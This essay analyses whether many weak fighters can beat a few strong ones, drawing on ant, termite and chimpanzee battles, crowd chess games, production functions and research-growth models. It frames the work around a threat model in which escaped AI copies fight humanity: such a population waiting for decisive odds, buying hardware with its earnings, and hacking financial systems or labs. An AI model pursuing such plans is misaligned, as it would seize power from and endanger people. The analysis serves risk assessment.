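Experimenters can repeat a fight and change only the numbers or only the terrain. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) did both in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, first with soldiers in a video game and then with ants.

### Knights, swordsmen and ants

The game was Age of Empires II, in which all soldiers of one type have the same health, speed and weapons. The researchers set strong soldiers, called Teutonic Knights, against weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. A single Knight beat any single Swordsman but lost to groups of five or more, according to *Ant Battles* in the trade magazine Professional Pest Manager. *Ant warfare* (Lymbery and colleagues, 2023) reports that on open ground, nine Knights could beat up to 50 Swordsmen, but 60 surrounded and overwhelmed them. When the researchers added water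 barriers, nine Knights could beat up to 70.

Between two barriers, only the Swordsmen at the front can reach a Knight, as with the Zulus at the Rorke's Drift barricades. Obstacles therefore move a fight from the square law toward the linear law, but in the game they moved it only part of the way. If the open battles followed the square law exactly, one Knight had about 31 times the quality of a Swordsman. In pure duels, nine Knights would then have beaten nearly 280 Swordsmen. The observed limit was 70, which implies that strength was still proportional to numbers raised to the power of about 1.7.

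In the second experiment, the researchers put 20 Australian meat ants in a plastic container with 5 to 200 Argentine ants, a much smaller invasive species. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. More meat ants died when they faced more opponents, and fewer died in the containers with strips.

However, ZME Science reports that the meat ants won every battle and killed all their opponents within 24 hours. The experiment therefore shows how numbers and obstacles affect the winners' losses, but not whether they can change who wins. A meat ant weighs nearly 40 times as much as an Argentine ant, so even 200 Argentine ants had only about a quarter of the meat ants' total mass. A fairer test would use about 800 Argentine ants, so that both sides had the same mass. It would also be closer to the choice an AI developer faces between using a fixed amount of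 compute to run many weak copies and using it to run a few strong ones.

Lymbery and colleagues suggest that invasive ants do well on disturbed land partly because clearing the undergrowth leaves an open battlefield. Defenders of a computer network can add obstacles by dividing it into parts with few connections between them, so that a large population of attacking agents has to pass through a few guarded points.

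### Ants and termites at different odds

Plowes and Adams (2005) measured deaths in fire ant fights at different numerical odds and found that a group's strength rose roughly in proportion to its size, as in the linear law. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, also cite a 2000 ant study by McGlynn as an experiment in which fighting behavior changed with the conditions. They argue that the conditions of a fight determine which of the two laws applies.

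Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, staged 27 battles between termites from rival colonies. Each battle had 50 termites, split 40 to 10, 25 to 25 or 10 to 40. When 40 fight 10 equally good fighters to the death, the square law predicts that the larger side will lose one or two members, and the linear law predicts that it will lose ten. The larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Videos showed that it won because greater numbers improved the quality of each fighter, as termites killed more effectively when they had nestmates around them. Lanchester had given a different reason for the larger side's advantage.

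Numbers had a stronger effect in a study of two closely related ants by Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*. One species is slightly larger and stronger in duels, and the other is more aggressive. The researchers ran five battles at each of seven starting sizes and counted the dead for up to five hours. The average deaths for five of these sizes were:

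| Stronger ants at start | Weaker ants at start | Stronger ants killed | Weaker ants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Under the linear law, the ratio of losses would be the same in every row. Instead, seven weaker ants died for each stronger one when the odds were 2 to 1, and fewer than one died at 3 to 1. Up to three of the weaker ants seized the same opponent, while the researchers never saw two of the stronger ants attack the same enemy. The sudden change between 13 and 14 may be partly luck, since there were only five battles of each size.

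*Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals*, from the same lecture notes as *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, explains why quality may count for more among animals than among riflemen. A good shot is no harder to hit than a bad one, but a strong ant is both better at killing and harder to kill. The notes therefore give quality an exponent of its own, so that a group's strength is

*q*^λ × *N*^θ

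where *q* is the quality of each fighter and *N* is their number. Lanchester's square law has λ = 1 and θ = 2. If λ is 2 and θ is 1, the two change places, and 100 fighters of triple quality can match 900 ordinary ones.

The notes also allow for crowding around a victim, where a tenth attacker adds less danger than the second does. In one version, the danger to each animal levels off as its side becomes more outnumbered, and reaches half its maximum at three to one. A side outnumbered 10 to 1 then needs about 24 times its opponents' quality, compared with 100 times under the square law.

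Computer security may be more like these fights than like rifle fire, because an agent that is good at finding flaws can use the same skill to repair its own side's software. If so, a gain in quality would help more than it does under Lanchester's laws.

Some ants also change how their opponents fight. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* describes a comparison of army ants and slave-making ants by the biologists Franks and Partridge. Army ants, which usually have the larger force, attack each nest all together as soon as they find it. Slave-making ants raid colonies that outnumber them, and many release chemicals that break the defense into one-on-one fights. People outnumbered by AI agents might similarly do better by disrupting communication between the agents than by trying to stop them one at a time.

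### Chimpanzees and the decision to fight

Chimpanzees seem to judge the odds before they fight. Wilson, Hauser and Wrangham (2001) played the recorded call of a single unfamiliar male to wild chimpanzees in Uganda. Groups with at least three adult males called back loudly and approached the loudspeaker together. Smaller groups usually stayed silent and approached less often.

Johnson and MacKay report that this behavior fits the square law better than the linear law. In *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) used a model based on the square law to predict that chimpanzees in this population should enter a fight between groups only if they outnumber the other side by 1.5 to 1. At that ratio, the larger side has 2.25 times the strength of the smaller side under the square law.

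Outnumbering the enemy also makes a fight safer for each attacker, as Johnson and MacKay show with a fight to the death between equally good fighters. If one side has a 3 to 1 advantage, each of its members has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law, but only about a 1 in 18 chance under the square law. This lower risk may explain why chimpanzees take part in deadly raids, in which several males attack a lone neighbor and one often holds the victim down. When groups of similar size meet, the chimpanzees scream and charge a lot, but few are injured.

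The playback experiments measured only willingness to approach, since the only opponent was a loudspeaker. Three males might reasonably approach one stranger under either law. Even in a real attack, adding more attackers would soon stop helping, because only three or four can reach one victim at a time.

A hostile AI population might also wait for a large advantage before attacking, as Karnofsky expects. But copies that expect to be restarted have less reason to be cautious than chimpanzees do, unless a failed attack would lead people to delete the stored model.

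### The World against Kasparov and Carlsen

Ants and game soldiers fight without discussing a plan first. Online chess matches between a champion and a crowd test whether many weaker thinkers can match a much better one.

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team played whichever move got the most votes, even if it fell short of a majority. Four young players appointed by the organizers recommended moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, coordinated much of the analysis on a public message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that no other game had taken him so much effort.

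Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a similar game on the website Chess.com in 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reports that any member could join the opposing team, and about 143,000 did. They voted on every move, and each side had 24 hours per move, according to LatestLY (2025). Chess.com had predicted an easy win for Carlsen, but the crowd drew by repeatedly checking his king.

Carlsen had a small advantage early on, but the crowd and its "mentor advisors" played accurately, The Week in Chess reports in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025). The game was a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorized openings were of little use to either side. Carlsen said the crowd had played "very, very sound chess" without choosing the most ambitious moves, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online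 Chess*.

The better result in 2025 does not show that a larger crowd plays better. Paul mentions three other such games in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. A crowd drew with Carlsen in 2002, when he was 11, but he beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014, and the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. The crowd won none of these games. The champions, crowds and rules all differed, and nobody tested how well the advisers would have done alone. By 2025, an ordinary laptop could run a chess program much stronger than Carlsen, and nobody could check whether any voters used one at home.

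### Why votes do not add up to a deeper search

To choose a good move, a chess player has to work out what might happen several moves later. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each further step, by either side, multiplies the number of possible positions by about 35. If 143,000 people divided the search perfectly, they could look only about three steps further ahead than one of them could alone. Good players ignore most of the legal moves. If they consider only six at each step, the group could look between six and seven steps further ahead.

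Voters all start from the same position and mostly examine the same few moves instead of dividing the search, so 143,000 voters may look no further ahead than 1,000 would. Voting can still prevent blunders, as long as most people do not make the same one. But it can also interrupt a plan, because the people who supported the first move may be outvoted on the second.

Better judgment can extend a search much further than more searchers can. A player who can examine a million positions, with six moves to consider at each step, can look about eight steps ahead. A player who could safely narrow the choice to three moves would see nearly 13 steps ahead with the same effort. Without better judgment, a team would need about 6,000 players, dividing the work perfectly, to see that far. These figures are illustrative, but the same arithmetic would apply to AI copies searching through possible plans.

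The crowds gained depth mainly from discussion. Finding a strong sequence of moves may take hours, but others can check it much faster once someone posts it. A crowd can therefore play nearly as well as its best analysts if the voters find their analysis and recognize that it is right. This failed late in the Kasparov game, when Krush's recommendation for move 58 did not appear in time. The voters chose a different move, which many participants blamed for the loss.

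### Lost effort and lost coordination

Even when everyone's work can be added together, groups usually achieve less than the total their members could achieve separately. In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men could pull on a rope. On average, one man pulled with a force of 63 kilograms, three with 160 and eight with 248. Eight men pulled only about four times as hard as one, and in Ringelmann's figures, the eighth man added almost nothing.

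The psychologist Ivan Steiner explained such results in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). A group achieves what its members are capable of, minus what it loses when they try less hard or combine their efforts poorly. Ringelmann's men may have relied on each other to do the work, or they may have pulled at different moments and in slightly different directions. His measurements alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

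Later experimenters separated reduced effort from poor coordination by making people believe they were in a group when they were working alone. Any loss then had to come from reduced effort, because there was nobody to coordinate with. Ingham and colleagues (1974) found that blindfolded volunteers pulled with about 15% less force when they thought several others were pulling behind them.

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) had people shout while loud noise played through their headphones, so that they could not hear each other. Those who thought they were shouting in a group of six made 74% as much noise as they did alone. In real groups of six, the noise per person was 36% of the level alone. Reduced effort therefore explains the fall to 74%, and poor coordination, such as shouting at slightly different times, cut the remaining noise by about half.

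Animals can also make less effort in larger groups. *Fight tactics in wood ants* (2011) reports that ants in smaller groups fight harder but die faster.

Lost effort may be less of a problem for AI copies. Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) found that people stopped slacking when they believed the experimenters could measure each person's output, and an operator can record everything a copy does. The coordination loss would remain, because copies that all work hard can still repeat or undo each other's work.

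Steiner also pointed out that the effect of numbers depends on the task. A group's pull on a rope depends on everyone's effort. A group solving a puzzle needs only one member to find the answer, while climbers roped together can go only as fast as the slowest. Adding people to a puzzle team helps partly because one of them may be unusually good at puzzles. A thousand copies of one model lack this variety, so adding copies helps less on puzzles, but they also have no especially weak member to hold them back.

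### Sharing complete working notes

Kasparov's opponents could post their analysis, but readers with different knowledge and skill still had to understand it. An AI copy can give another copy of the same model its complete working notes, including the ideas it tried and rejected. The second copy has the same skills and can continue from there, so a population of copies should lose much less than a human crowd does when its members hand work to each other.

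Reading the notes still takes compute. If 1,000 copies each write 1,000 tokens and read what all the others have written, each reads about a million tokens, and the whole population reads about a billion. With ten times as many copies, each would have to read ten times as much, and the population would read a hundred times as much in total. To avoid this, a few copies could read everything and pass on only the important parts. The others would then depend on those few to recognize a good idea and report it in time, much as the World Team depended on Krush.

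## Economic models of what more workers add to output

Even copies that coordinated perfectly would still need equipment and other resources. A chemist needs a laboratory, for example, and a truck driver needs a truck. Economists model this dependence with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of labor, machinery and other inputs. How much an agent population adds to output depends on how far extra workers can make up for a shortage of other inputs, and on whether they can produce those inputs themselves.

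### More labor, the same capital

Suppose output *Y* depends on labor *L* and capital *K*, which includes buildings, machines and vehicles. If all three equal 1 today, a standard formula is

*Y* = (0.65 × *L*^*r* + 0.35 × *K*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

With these weights, workers now receive 65% of all income and the owners of capital 35%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 10% cheaper relative to capital, firms use about 10% more labor per machine when σ is 1, but only about 5% more when σ is 0.5. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *L*^0.65 × *K*^0.35.

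With capital fixed, more labor multiplies output by these amounts:

| Labor | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 20 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 | 2.0 |

When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how high output can go. At σ = 0.5, output is 1 ÷ (0.65/*L* + 0.35/*K*). As labor grows with *K* fixed at 1, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9.

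*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a recent estimate by Young that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.4 to 0.5. At that elasticity, a workforce ten times as large brings most of the gain in output that an unlimited one would. But no economy has ever added workers on this scale, and firms with time to redesign their methods might find uses for them that don't appear in past data.

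The elasticity matters little for the first population in Karnofsky's scenario. About 300 million copies running nonstop would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees, or a quarter of the world's working-age population. If each copy could do any job as well as the average worker, output would rise by about 15% at all three elasticities. The ceiling becomes important only when copies greatly outnumber people.

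### Workers who build their own complements

Workers also build factories, chips and power stations. If labor and capital both grow tenfold, output grows tenfold whatever the elasticity. The ceilings in the table therefore last only until workers produce more capital.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, model an economy that can buy workers in the same way. Each year it invests a share *s* of its output, partly in ordinary capital and partly in AI systems that each do one person's work. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. In their model, this happens if an AI worker costs less than

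$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

To estimate the cost of an AI worker, they assume it needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 FLOP per second. At the prices they use, hardware this fast costs around $15,000. Growth is then explosive, even without improvements in technology, if the economy invests at least 20% of its output, as many countries have done.

The required investment depends heavily on the cost of a worker. If each worker also needed a robot body, bringing its total cost to $50,000, the economy would have to invest 46% of its output. Computation alone may cost much less than assumed. Even at the compute-intensive end of Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, a worker would need about $2,700 of hardware, and investing 6% of output would be enough. However, GPT-5 could not do a whole human job, so the 6% figure only illustrates how much the required investment changes with cost.

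The economists Trammell and Korinek find that, across many models, growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Some inputs, such as land and minerals, would still be fixed. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in a formula with σ = 1, ten times as much of everything else yields 7.9 times the output, so fixed land limits output much less than fixed capital does.

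### One poor step

A larger workforce may also fail to make up for poor work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) considers products that need many steps, where a mistake in any step can ruin the result. The theory is named after the O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because they failed in the cold. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*, and mistakes are independent, the whole product succeeds with probability *q*^*n*. A product with ten steps succeeds about 35% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable.

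Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef. But a firm can run as many chains as it likes. In a ten-step chain, the less reliable workers need 2.6 times as many chains to make the same number of good products. With 100 steps, they need about 14,000 times as many. Small differences in quality therefore matter most in long tasks, which are also what distinguish agents from chatbots.

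Checking changes this result. Kremer also describes production in stages, where workers can spot a ruined item and stop wasting effort on it. For ten steps at 90% reliability, the average work needed per good product is:

- 29 steps if nobody notices mistakes until the end.
- 19 steps if workers discard an item as soon as a step fails.
- 11 steps if they can return to the last good version and repeat only the failed step.

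Workers with 99% reliability and no checks also need 11 steps. Software agents, unlike a surgeon or a rocket crew, can usually save a good version and return to it, so perfect checking at no cost would let the weaker agents match the stronger ones with almost no extra work.

Copies could instead vote on every step. If five copies are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 99.1% of the time, and all ten steps succeed 92% of the time. Voting makes up for less of the copies' unreliability when their mistakes overlap, and if all five make the same mistakes, the success rate stays at 35%, the same as for one copy.

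In the O-ring formula, good workers are also less valuable when they work with bad ones. If nine steps have 99% reliability and the tenth has 50%, the product succeeds only 46% of the time, and adding more copies at the first nine steps can't change that. When AI designs a machine and inexperienced people assemble it, much of the AI's skill could be wasted.

### What copied workers earn

Karnofsky expects AI copies to pay for more hardware out of their earnings, but how long they could do so depends on wages. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines can take over human jobs, for example as "uploads," computer simulations of particular people's brains. At first, computers are expensive and do few jobs, and human wages rise with output. Once machine workers are cheap enough, firms create them until the last one earns just enough to cover its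 cost.

Wages then fall with the price of computers, which in Hanson's example halves every two years. Wages may eventually drop below what a person needs to live on. But the economy's growth rate rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, so people who own a constant share of the capital become much richer. Jobs that only humans can do slow this growth. In one version, these jobs keep a fifth of labor's former weight in the production function, and output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

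Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less bleak about wages than Hanson. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to compute, and a person earns what it would cost to replace them with compute. This wage does not fall to zero, and on average it is higher than before. The results differ because a unit of compute keeps its value in Restrepo's model, however much there is, but loses value in Hanson's as it gets cheaper to make. Workers' share of income shrinks in both models, and in Restrepo's it approaches zero as nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

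The first few escaped copies could therefore earn a skilled person's salary and keep most of it. Once hundreds of millions of copies competed for the same work, each would earn little more than its running costs. A population that rented its hardware would have almost nothing left to invest, while one that owned its hardware could grow rich.

If capital is scarce, adding workers can reduce total wages. In the formula with an elasticity σ of 0.5 and fixed capital, total wages peak when the workforce is a little less than twice its present size. If AI copies bring the workforce to ten times its present size, they make up 90% of workers but earn only 14% of income. At 100 times, they make up 99% of workers and earn 2%. With an elasticity σ of 1, these income shares would be 59% and 64%.

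### Explosive growth and weak links

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that economists' forecasts of how much growth AI will add over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% a year. Much of the disagreement is about how badly the tasks that AI cannot do would hold back the rest.

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, divides work into many tasks. AI workers add to human workers in the tasks that AI can do, and people do the others alone. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks left to people limit total output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, nevertheless found that growth could exceed 20% a year even if AI could do only 30% of tasks. For growth above 30% a year, AI had to be able to do 50–70% of tasks.

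The reason is partly that people can change jobs. If AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts and everyone who used to do them moved to the other 70%, the model's total labor input would rise about 2.5-fold, or 20% a year over five years. If nobody could move, it would rise only 1.7-fold. These are one-time gains, so fast growth lasts only while AI takes over more tasks. If all displaced workers moved, labor input could reach at most about 6 times today's level with 50% of tasks automated, and about 350 times with 90%.

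Potlogea and Ho distrust the model's exact numbers. It predicted growth of 23% for 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. One of the largest actual plans, OpenAI's Stargate project, was for $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap between these investment figures. When they added obstacles such as cautious investors and workers who cannot change jobs, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. However, Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that AI systems without bodies can replace people at every task in the model, although many tasks would require robots.

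Jones and Tonetti think the tasks left to people, which they call weak links, matter much more. Their elasticity between tasks is 0.3. If AI did a fixed set of tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of output's cost, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would add less than 1% to output. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely might be a third of the economy, and an unlimited amount of it would add only 18%. The 18% figure is the most direct estimate of what a very large population of AI copies without bodies could add.

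The estimate assumes that people stay in their current jobs. If all the people who had done the cognitive work moved to equally productive physical jobs, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. With *GATE*'s elasticity of about 0.6 and no one changing jobs, the gain would be 87%. The two sides could therefore agree on what AI can do and still give estimates of its effect that differ several-fold.

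In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, machines improve and gradually take over more tasks. If machines improve as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, that limit makes no visible difference to the economy for about the first 75 years.

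Their evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. They estimate that at least 87% of the productivity growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had been limited to the tasks they did that year. This supports the idea that improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon brings little benefit. But the calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines took over and when, a method they call "heroic." If tasks were automated at half the estimated rate, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

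Models without weak links give very different answers. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes one in which automating just 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, because an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives an intermediate estimate that AI will add 3–9% a year, probably near the bottom of that range.

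Most people expect much less growth. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected major advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance that widespread automation and then explosive growth will occur by the end of the century.

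The consequences of a weak link depend heavily on whether it disappears in ten years or lasts forever. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, output grows explosively once machines can do everything. For a population of software agents, the largest remaining weak link is physical work.

### How fast robots could arrive

Unlike a new AI copy, which needs only available hardware, a new robot needs motors, gears and a factory. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but the trend may not last because it started from a tiny base and most of the robots are for research and marketing. Manufacturers made far more robots of other kinds, including about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were vacuum cleaners.

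Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that money is no obstacle. In past emergency buildups, such as American production of tanks and aircraft in World War II, the yearly growth factor typically rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. A similar rise would bring humanoid production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Their study of factories and parts gives lower numbers. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if everything goes quickly, and more than two years in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers used the world's entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

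Given both limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Ten million robots would be one for every 3 to 17 of the agents that Li and Bye estimate the world's hardware could run by 2027, and would equal 0.2% of the working-age population. For several years, an AI population would have to rely mostly on humans for manual work.

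The forecast assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that build other robots. This omission matters more over time. If 10 million robots doubled in number every year, they would match the world's working-age population in about nine years.

If a million robots were enough to keep an AI side's servers running, the world could make that many in a year by 2030. But they would belong to many owners and work in places that people control. Weapons could be available sooner than robot workers. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, because drones need fewer special parts and no purpose-built factories.

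### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Economic growth could in principle produce a decisive advantage without a war. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research organization, considers an economy whose growth rate rises with its size, because output buys AI workers who produce more output. The equation it uses is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting size and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and they do not trade. By the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader's share has risen to 86%. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed at 60%.

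Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought considers reaching that share possible for a country that leads in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

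The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the strongest objection. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are there. An American AI might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to block profitable sales and make the country poorer for a time. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort.

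A single company would face a more extreme version of the same shortage of physical capital. Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it would need to double its holdings every month to overtake everyone else in nine months. At Forethought's estimate of one doubling a year soon after human-level AI arrives, this would take about nine years, and rivals would probably have caught up by then. Forethought adds in a later note that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves its own software dramatically.

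### From output to power

Forethought deliberately leaves out military action. Other countries could attack, blockade or sabotage a leader, and would have the most reason to do so before it became too strong to stop. Governments could also tax a company or seize its servers. An AI population that produced half of the world's output would control none of it if people owned the hardware and could enforce their ownership.

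Output becomes military power only when a side spends it on force. A side with 60% of world output that spends 5% of it on its military has a military budget equal to 3% of world output. A side with 40% that spends 20% has more to fight with, because its budget equals 8% of world output. Biddle's work on twentieth-century wars suggests that even the amount spent may not decide the result.

Total output also doesn't show how much a country depends on particular goods. Forethought notes that no country can make advanced chips alone, and that without the Dutch company ASML the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print them. A small country can therefore do more damage by withholding one essential part than you would expect from its share of world output. Forethought expects that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader could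 recover given time, but an AI side in the middle of a conflict might not have it.

Weak links limit how much AI can raise output but help an attacker. AI must improve nearly every link in the chain to raise output greatly, but may need to break only one to cause a disaster. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A few very capable copies could do this while producing almost none of the world's output, while millions of weaker ones might never succeed.

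## Models of what more researchers add to discovery

A whole population can use the same discovery at once, unlike a machine, which only one worker can use at a time. If one AI copy finds a way to run its model on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If another designs a better drone or finds a new way to break into computers, every copy can use that too. A population of human-level researchers could therefore turn its numbers into technology that its opponents lack, and might win with it. Karnofsky's scenario depends on this, since the AI copies in it research both weapons and ways to run more copies.

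Such an advantage lasts only until others make or steal the same discovery, so the pace of research matters as much as its results. A developer with a six-month lead is half a year of progress ahead at today's pace, but five years ahead if its AI researchers develop technology ten times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, though no model can yet design its successor without people.

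### The standard equation

Economists usually describe discovery with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort, then

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

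When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, and a millionfold increase makes progress a thousand times as fast. Historical growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β, so the value of λ itself is largely a guess.

The speedup also fades if the research population stays the same size, however large it is. Suppose technology grows by 2% a year, β is 1, and research suddenly becomes a thousand times as fast. After one year, technology reaches 21 times its original level. After ten years it reaches 201 times that level, but it is growing by only 10% a year.

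A low λ favors having faster copies over having more of them. Researchers who think and experiment ten times as fast make ten times the progress, because they do the same work in the same order, but ten times as many researchers make only 10^λ times the progress. By Dean's figures, the same chips can run 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are 30 times as fast. If experiments keep up with the copies, the fast population makes more progress whenever λ is below about 0.56. When λ is 0.5, it makes 1.4 times as much progress as the larger population.

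### Harder ideas and Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared progress with research effort in several fields. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

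Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of the transistor count. If the chips themselves had done the research, each improvement would have added more research effort than the next one required, and progress would have sped up.

### Research that adds researchers

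Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this possibility for AI software. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and the amount of hardware stays constant. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further.

The simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes one and a half times as many, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Efficiency in the model would then become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would prevent this.

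In general, whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. In the standard equation, *r* equals λ ÷ β. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days when *r* is 3. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good within a year.

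The number of AI researchers at the start affects the pace of progress but not whether it accelerates. With *N* times as many copies, each doubling takes 1/*N*^λ as long, but the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is the same. Progress could therefore slow down with a million copies, but accelerate with a thousand if *r* were high enough.

Eth and Davidson collect these estimates of *r* from past research:

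| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer examples in games and similar tasks | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computer hardware over a longer period | about 7 |

Most of the software estimates are above 1, but they are uncertain. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson argue that the true value for AI software is higher than these estimates suggest, because the estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. Including these raises their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for experiments, which the AI researchers in this scenario would not have.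 Both adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and each is large enough to move *r* across the threshold.

They expect the AI workforce to do the work of millions of top researchers, but their guess at the initial speedup is modest. AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and they suggest the doubling time might fall to one or two months. If the research workforce grew a hundredfold, this three- to sixfold speedup would correspond to a λ of only about 0.24 to 0.39.

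### Steps that must happen in sequence

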